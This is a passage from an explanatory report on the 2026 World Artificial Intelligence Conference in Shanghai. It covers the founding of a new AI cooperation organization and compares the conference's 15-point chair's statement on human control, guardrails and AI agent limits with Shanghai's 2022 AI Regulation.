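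In 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, opened the conference in person and announced the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He called for AI to serve "shared prosperity and common security", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries had signed the founding agreement the day before, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

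The conference also produced a 15-point statement, which Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives in full. The Chinese version, *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026), uses the same term for "agile governance" as Li's speech and the Regulation. It also repeats the slogan about balancing development and security and, much like Article 65, recommends managing AI by category and level of risk.

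The new material concerns the systems themselves. Point 7 says AI must always remain "under human control". Point 8 warns that advanced models could threaten power, finance, telecommunications and transport, and calls on the world's leading AI companies to add "necessary guardrails" to their models. Point 9 says AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, need clear limits on what they may decide and do, and a way to trace their actions. The 2022 Regulation has no such rules for agents or advanced models.

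The statement is not a law, however, and point 8 only sets out what companies "should" do. The Regulation was narrower but placed legal duties on named groups, including employers and the city government. The new organization will be headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to help countries of the Global South develop AI faster, and governance is listed last, after innovation and application, among the abilities it is meant to strengthen.
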